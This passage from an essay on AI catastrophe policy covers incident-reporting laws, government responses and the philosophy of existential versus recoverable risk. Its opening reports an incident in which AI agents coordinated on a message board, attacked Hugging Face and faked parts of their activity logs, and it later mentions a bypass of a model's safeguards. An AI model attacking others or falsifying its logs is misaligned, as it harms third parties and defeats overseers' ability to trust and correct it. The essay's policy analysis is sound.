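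California's rule did not apply to the July 2026 intrusion, its first major test. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a shared message board, 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and some faked parts of their own activity logs. A state official told a hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law does not require companies to report some incidents. Three of its four categories require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company might not know whether an incident meets all of these conditions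 until somebody has investigated it, and reports are meant to start that investigation. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of unexpected or worrying events, including those inside a company, and letting regulators adjust the list over time.

The gap arose partly because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, says it would have covered the intrusion. OpenAI opposed that bill, but The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that in August 2026 the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. OpenAI also paused a type of training for two weeks on models it planned to release. A Google DeepMind employee doubted that competitors would follow, because only the leading companies are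 in a position to slow down.

Members of Congress responded to the intrusion with bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to report incidents and be able to shut down their models, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency write standards for securing AI agents, Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. But one of the Kill Switch Act's sponsors had already introduced a separate incident-reporting bill in late June, before anyone outside OpenAI knew of the intrusion, as Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) shows. In the autumn, IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* described the chance of an AI safety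 law before the November election as small.

The US government acted much faster on a warning about two Anthropic models. On June 12, 2026, it ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that nobody had shown it a harmful result.

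The Commerce Secretary withdrew the controls about two weeks later, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 by July 1. The episode shows that a government can stop the use of a leading model within hours. It is much weaker evidence of learning, because the government never published its reasons in detail, so other developers could not tell what to fix. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes a similar complaint about the administration's later rules for the most advanced models, which the administration reportedly finished in August but did not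 publish.

Warnings from employees also drew attention. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported a surge in public attention to the risk. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had also signed a letter calling for slower development. Coxon resigned less than two months after the news of the Hugging Face intrusion, so it is hard to say how strong the reaction to his warning would have been without that incident.

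British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists its four aims: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check developers' work, and that AI serves the public good. Britain's AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nothing reliably proves they will work on stronger systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

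A week before Burnham set out the compact in late November, attackers hit the government department that pays pensions and benefits. He thought AI tools had probably helped them, and he ordered a review of cyber defences across the government in response. The attack cannot have prompted his plan for a global agreement, because he had already announced the plan by September 22 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

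| Action | What prompted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU incident reporting | Warnings | Law |
| California's SB 53 | Warnings | Law |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models | A warning about safeguards | Lifted after about two weeks |
| Kill Switch and Stop Rogue AI bills | Actual harm at Hugging Face | Bills |
| OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53 | The same harm | Request |
| Reaction to Coxon's resignation | A warning, soon after that harm | Public attention |
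| Manchester Compact | Mainly warnings | Proposal |
| British review of cyber defences | Actual harm to a government department | Review |

Warnings led to both laws in the table, which is evidence that governments sometimes regulate before a disaster. Comparing these laws with the response to more recent events is unfair, though, because legislators had years to write the older laws and only months to respond to the intrusion. The laws are also mild: they require companies to publish plans and report problems, but don't by themselves stop anyone from building a more dangerous system. Governments may still need a disaster, or much stronger evidence than they have now, before they accept burdensome rules.

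### Learning from another country's failure

Countries with different rules can learn from each other's mistakes. A West German company began selling the drug thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. In the United States, government reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve it without better evidence of its safety. By the time doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects in 1961, it had harmed more than 10,000 babies around the world, but fewer than 20 in the United States. Congress strengthened American drug law in 1962, largely because of the harm in other countries.

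If every country had approved thalidomide at the same time, the damage would have been much greater. Differences between countries' rules protected Americans and gave doctors a comparison, but only because the drug's effects stayed in the countries where people took it and because doctors published what they saw. A contagious disease can cross a border before anyone has learned from the first outbreak. Thalidomide also harmed many children, and the lesson did not help them.

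Some AI failures would stay local. If one country lets AI systems approve hospital treatment and another requires a doctor's signature, officials can compare the results after a few years. But an AI system that copies itself to foreign servers would spread before officials could make such a comparison, and a model that anyone can download is available even in countries with strict rules. Countries need to agree in advance on minimum precautions against dangers of this kind. Britain has decided to seek that agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If negotiations are slow, Britain could be left with neither an agreement nor a law.

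Other countries can learn from local harm only if they hear about it. Developers submit their reports to California confidentially, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains, and the law, as published on CounselStack, exempts the reports from public-records requests. This protects trade secrets and may keep attackers from learning about unfixed flaws. State officials may still pass a report to the federal government. Arnold and Llerena criticize some other state laws that restrict such sharing. They add that the EU's AI Act lets European authorities exchange confidential information with countries that sign an agreement to protect it, so American officials could learn from a report filed in Brussels even if no American law required one.

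## How much priority unrecoverable catastrophes should get

Governments that prepare for AI disasters have to divide limited money and staff between recoverable and unrecoverable ones. The right split depends partly on how much worse it is for humanity to lose its future than to suffer terribly and rebuild. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

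With today's population, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion people and the second only 80 million more. Parfit cared so much about the last 1% because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If people survive the first war and recover, nearly all of human history may still lie ahead. He thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret losing the happiness that later generations would have had. Others care less about the sum of happiness than about science, art and progress towards a just world, and would expect the greatest achievements to come in future centuries.

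More people judge human extinction uniquely bad when they think about the future. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* (Shulman and Thornley, 2024) describes a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

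### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom turned this kind of reasoning into a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which says that people who want to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives 100 years, there will be 10^16 lives. Cutting the chance of losing them by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, then saves 100 million lives on average. On these figures, a recoverable disaster matters mainly because it might lead to a permanent one.

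*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) objects that a change can be permanent and bad without being an existential catastrophe. In its example, small terrorist groups have a 1% chance of killing everyone with advanced bioweapons this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but would also make the future 5% worse forever by reducing cultural diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If a good future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Maxipok still favours the world government, because it is based only on the probability of existential catastrophe.

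The rule would work well if nearly every possible future were either very good or almost worthless, but a permanent dictator could make society anything from terrible to excellent, depending on what the dictator wanted. *Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that spreading power widely deserves priority alongside preventing existential catastrophes. A loss can also be unrecoverable without being an existential catastrophe. For example, a permanent 5% loss falls far below the threshold Greaves suggests.

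### People who might never exist

Some people reject Parfit's conclusion because they give no weight to people who might never exist. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites the philosophers Jan Narveson and Johann Frick for this kind of neutrality about creating happy people. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills people and leaves their projects unfinished, but the absence of later generations is not a further loss. Parfit's two wars then differ by little more than 80 million deaths.

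Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what this would mean for AI. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the medical assumption. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. Both figures also assume a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom lets safety improve with time, waiting is often better, though usually for less than ten years.

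In this model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 97% of people, so the model leaves out the difference that Parfit thought most important. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the model a possible part of a more complex view.

A strict version of the view also has trouble with recoverable disasters in the distant future. Parfit imagines a risky energy policy that causes a catastrophe centuries later. By then the policy has affected who met whom and when they had children, so its victims would never have been born under a safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the policy was worse for nobody. Parfit was sure there was some moral objection to the policy but admitted he had not found a principle to explain it. Giving future people some weight, though less than people alive now, avoids both extremes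 but leaves open how much weight is right.

### When high risk makes prevention less valuable

Thorstad has another objection, which applies even if future people count as much as people alive today. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that the more dangerous someone thinks the future is, the less they should expect to gain from preventing any one catastrophe.

Suppose every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same chance of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is v(1−r)/r, which is 4v if r is 20% and 999v if r is 0.1%. Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f but leave later risks unchanged. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, which covers this century and everything they can expect afterwards. The gain is therefore

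fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The reduction is larger when the initial risk is higher, but another catastrophe will then probably follow sooner. This is valuable, but worth far less than the amounts in Bostrom's argument. Thorstad adds that calling Bostrom's reduction "small" is misleading, because it applies to the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be less than about two in a million.

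Even if later centuries are more valuable than this one, the argument still fails for people who think the risk is high. If this century is worth v, the second 2v, the third 3v and so on, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 50v when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only 0.5v when it is 20%.

Thorstad accepts that prevention could be worth far more if humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period followed by lasting safety. The table gives his results for a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period.

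| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

He compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to devote almost everything to surviving. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

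Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom, wealth or space settlement will bring lasting safety soon enough. For example, a colony on Mars would offer little protection from a superintelligence that had already taken over Earth. His argument has a large gap when applied to AI, because he sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing other risks. He does so because it raises too many questions for one paper.

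*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that AI may be a danger people face mainly once, when they first build superintelligence, rather than a constant risk in every century. It adds that nobody knows the long-run rate. The economist Nicholas Stern assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year in his review of climate change, while another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thought this at least ten times too high. Humanity has about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years if the annual risk is 0.1%, and a 37% chance if it is 0.01%. Someone who finds the two rates equally believable should average these chances and get about 18%, almost all of which comes from the lower rate.

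*Rule high stakes in, not out* makes a similar argument about the time of perils. If the best case in Thorstad's table, worth 160v, has a 1% chance of being correct, and the cut is otherwise worth only 0.1v, the cut's expected value is about 1.7v, 17 times its value under the pessimistic model alone.

A commenter objected that expecting the future to be enormously valuable on average requires implausible confidence that extinction will be almost impossible in distant centuries, but later withdrew the objection. The risk only has to fall slowly. Suppose it is 1/2 in the second century, 1/3 in the third and 1/N in century N. The chance of surviving through century N is then 1/N, and the expected number of centuries survived, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, grows without limit.

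These replies weaken Thorstad's conclusion, but the answer then depends on a guess about an unlikely case. In the example, 94% of the value comes from the 1% chance. If that chance were 0.1%, the total would fall from 1.7v to about 0.26v. The commenter who withdrew the objection still had reservations about letting small chances of very high stakes guide decisions.

### The risk of neglecting likelier disasters

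Relying on such guesses can take money away from people it would almost certainly help. Thorstad re-examines a proposal to spend $250 billion on biosecurity to cut the risk of extinction from biological catastrophes by 1%. The original estimates assumed that humanity would last a million years if it avoided such a catastrophe. Thorstad adds a 20% chance per century of extinction from all causes. The last column also assumes that the spending lowers the risk only in this century.

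| Estimated biological risk per century | Original cost per year of life | With other risks included | If only this century's risk falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. By that standard, biosecurity is competitive only if the biological risk is near the top of the range, or if the total risk is much lower than 20%.

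However, these costs are weighed only against the benefit of avoiding extinction. Better laboratories and faster vaccines would also prevent ordinary pandemics. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. If such pandemics happen about once a century, that cut would prevent a fifth of them. Shulman and Thornley expect their biosecurity measures to cost less and achieve more, so the spending makes sense even without counting the benefit of avoiding extinction.

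Nuclear war is a harder case. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. A government that cared only about permanent losses would probably move money from preventing nuclear war to AI safety, even though a nuclear war could kill billions. The main argument against doing so is that a nuclear war would also leave humanity less able to deal with the next threat, so preventing one would reduce existential risk by more than the 0.1% suggests.

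### A case based on living people

Shulman, an adviser to the funder Open Philanthropy, and Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, argue that governments can justify much more spending without settling any of these disputes. They use the cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, 500 times Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold.

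They start from Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a 17% risk, or about 1.85% per decade. They then propose measures for the United States, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research, and assume that these would cut the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points.

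| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of a global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| Chance that a given American dies if one happens (5 billion deaths among fewer than 9 billion people) | 5/9 |
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved on average, out of 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
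| Cost of the measures | Less than $400 billion |

The $7 million is the "value of a statistical life", which economists estimate from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average. The $7 million figure is the lowest in the range the US Department of Transportation uses. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits would be 20 times the cost.

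The weakest input is the estimate of how much the measures would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley judge that they would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 possible versions of today's world, a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points. Removing 0.1 points would eliminate about a twentieth of the risk they estimate, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it. With their other conservative assumptions, the measures would stop being worthwhile if they cut the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

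The case counts only deaths, so if 5 billion people died, the calculated loss would be the same whether the survivors recovered in 50 years or never did. If everyone died, the fraction killed would rise from 5/9 to 1, and the benefit of prevention would rise from $646 billion to about $1.16 trillion. By this measure, extinction is only 1.8 times as bad as a recoverable disaster that kills 5 billion people, and a bloodless takeover counts as no loss. Ord's 10% for AI is also an awkward starting point, because his existential catastrophes include permanent dystopias that might kill far fewer than 5 billion people.

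Discounting future harms would remove most of the weight of a permanent loss. At a discount rate of 7% a year, one death today counts as much as about 870 deaths a century from now. Parfit accepted giving less weight to harms that are less likely to happen, but objected to giving harms less weight just because they happen later.

Shulman and Thornley would have governments take permanence into account by counting what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. American officials have already counted what people without disabilities would pay to make buildings accessible to wheelchair users. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on it. That money could pay for refuges, which would save very few people now alive but might let humanity rebuild after a catastrophe.

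They think a policy like this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that put future generations first, because the cheapest measures already pass the ordinary test and each further measure achieves less. This seems more convincing for pandemics than for a permanent dictatorship, because a standard calculation based on deaths gives a government no reason to limit its own power.

### Which measures serve both classes

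Many precautions would help against both recoverable and unrecoverable disasters, so people who disagree about Parfit can still support them.

| Measure | Recoverable disasters | Unrecoverable catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Prevents or shrinks pandemics | Makes an extinction-level pandemic less likely |
| Secure software | Makes outages rarer and shorter | Denies an escaped AI system computers and money |
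| Incident response | Limits the damage | Can stop an AI system while people still have control |
| Resilient food | Prevents famine | Makes a permanent collapse less likely |
| Alignment research | Prevents some accidents | Main defence against an AI takeover |
| Limits on concentrated power | Little direct help | Main defence against permanent dictatorship |
| Refuges and plans for rebuilding | Save few lives at first | Help survivors avoid permanent collapse |

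The dispute about future generations matters most when a government has to choose between a measure that reduces the risk of both recoverable and unrecoverable catastrophes and one that mainly reduces the risk of unrecoverable ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that two programmes cost the same. A biosecurity programme cuts the chance of a recoverable disaster with a billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points and the chance of extinction by 0.01 points. An alignment programme cuts only the chance of extinction, but by 0.02 points. If extinction is as bad as the deaths of the 8 billion people now alive, the biosecurity programme is slightly better. If counting future generations makes extinction more than ten times as bad as the recoverable disaster, the alignment programme is better. Even a modest concern for future generations can therefore change the decision, without Bostrom's enormous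 numbers.

Measures that protect mainly against permanent outcomes can also work against each other. Alignment research could produce AI systems that reliably obey whoever controls them, which would help a dictator as much as an elected government. A world authority strong enough to stop every dangerous AI project might be impossible to remove. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that major international treaties should need renewal, so that such arrangements stay reversible.

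### Who can do what

Developers are best placed to find and fix faults in their own models. They can test a model before release, protect its weights from theft, monitor how people use it and withdraw it within hours. But they should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish actors would rationally take bigger gambles with advanced AI than humanity as a whole should, even if they value their own survival.

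Competition makes this worse, because the developer who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. Suppose the true risk of releasing a system is 10%, and five companies estimate it at 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%. Their average estimate is correct. But if each company would release the system whenever its own estimate is below 5%, the one that estimates 2% will release it even though the other four hold back.

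States can set a limit for all five. They can also pay for things that protect everyone but earn no profit, such as food reserves and disease monitoring, and only they can make binding treaties. No country has enough reason to pay for global safety alone, since much of the benefit goes to others. For example, a $1 trillion measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States on Shulman and Thornley's conservative figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

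A state with very capable AI could also become the threat. Courts, journalists, universities and campaign groups therefore need enough independence and access to find out what governments and companies are doing. They can also work on problems that governments and companies have little reason to raise. Shulman and Thornley note that a safer world is in most people's interest, but hardly anyone gains personally from campaigning for it. Politicians have little reason to act if voters know little about the danger, so people willing to work for others' benefit can make a large difference. Journalists, universities and campaign groups can't recall a model or order a shutdown, so they depend on courts and legislatures that can.

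### Why liability is not enough

Legal liability gives companies a reason to prevent recoverable disasters. If a developer's negligence causes its AI system to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital can sue. The prospect of paying damages encourages both the developer and its competitors to take precautions.

This incentive weakens when the harm is much greater than the company's wealth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of a disaster that would do $50 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $500 billion, but the company can lose at most the $500 billion it is worth, so its expected payment is at most $5 billion, or 1% of the expected harm. Compulsory insurance could raise that share, but no insurer could pay $50 trillion either.

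After an unrecoverable catastrophe, nobody would pay compensation. Extinction would leave no claimants or courts. After a permanent takeover, people would still be alive, but whoever had taken over would control the courts, and no sum could restore the freedom of later generations. Parfit similarly argues that the possibility of compensating future victims of today's policies is irrelevant if nobody will actually pay them.

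Legislators who want to discourage such gambles therefore have to act before any harm occurs. They can require outside tests before a company trains or releases a dangerous model, and give a regulator the power to stop the work. They can also fine a company for skipping a test or breaking other safety rules even when nobody gets hurt, because the company can still pay the fine and a court can still collect it.
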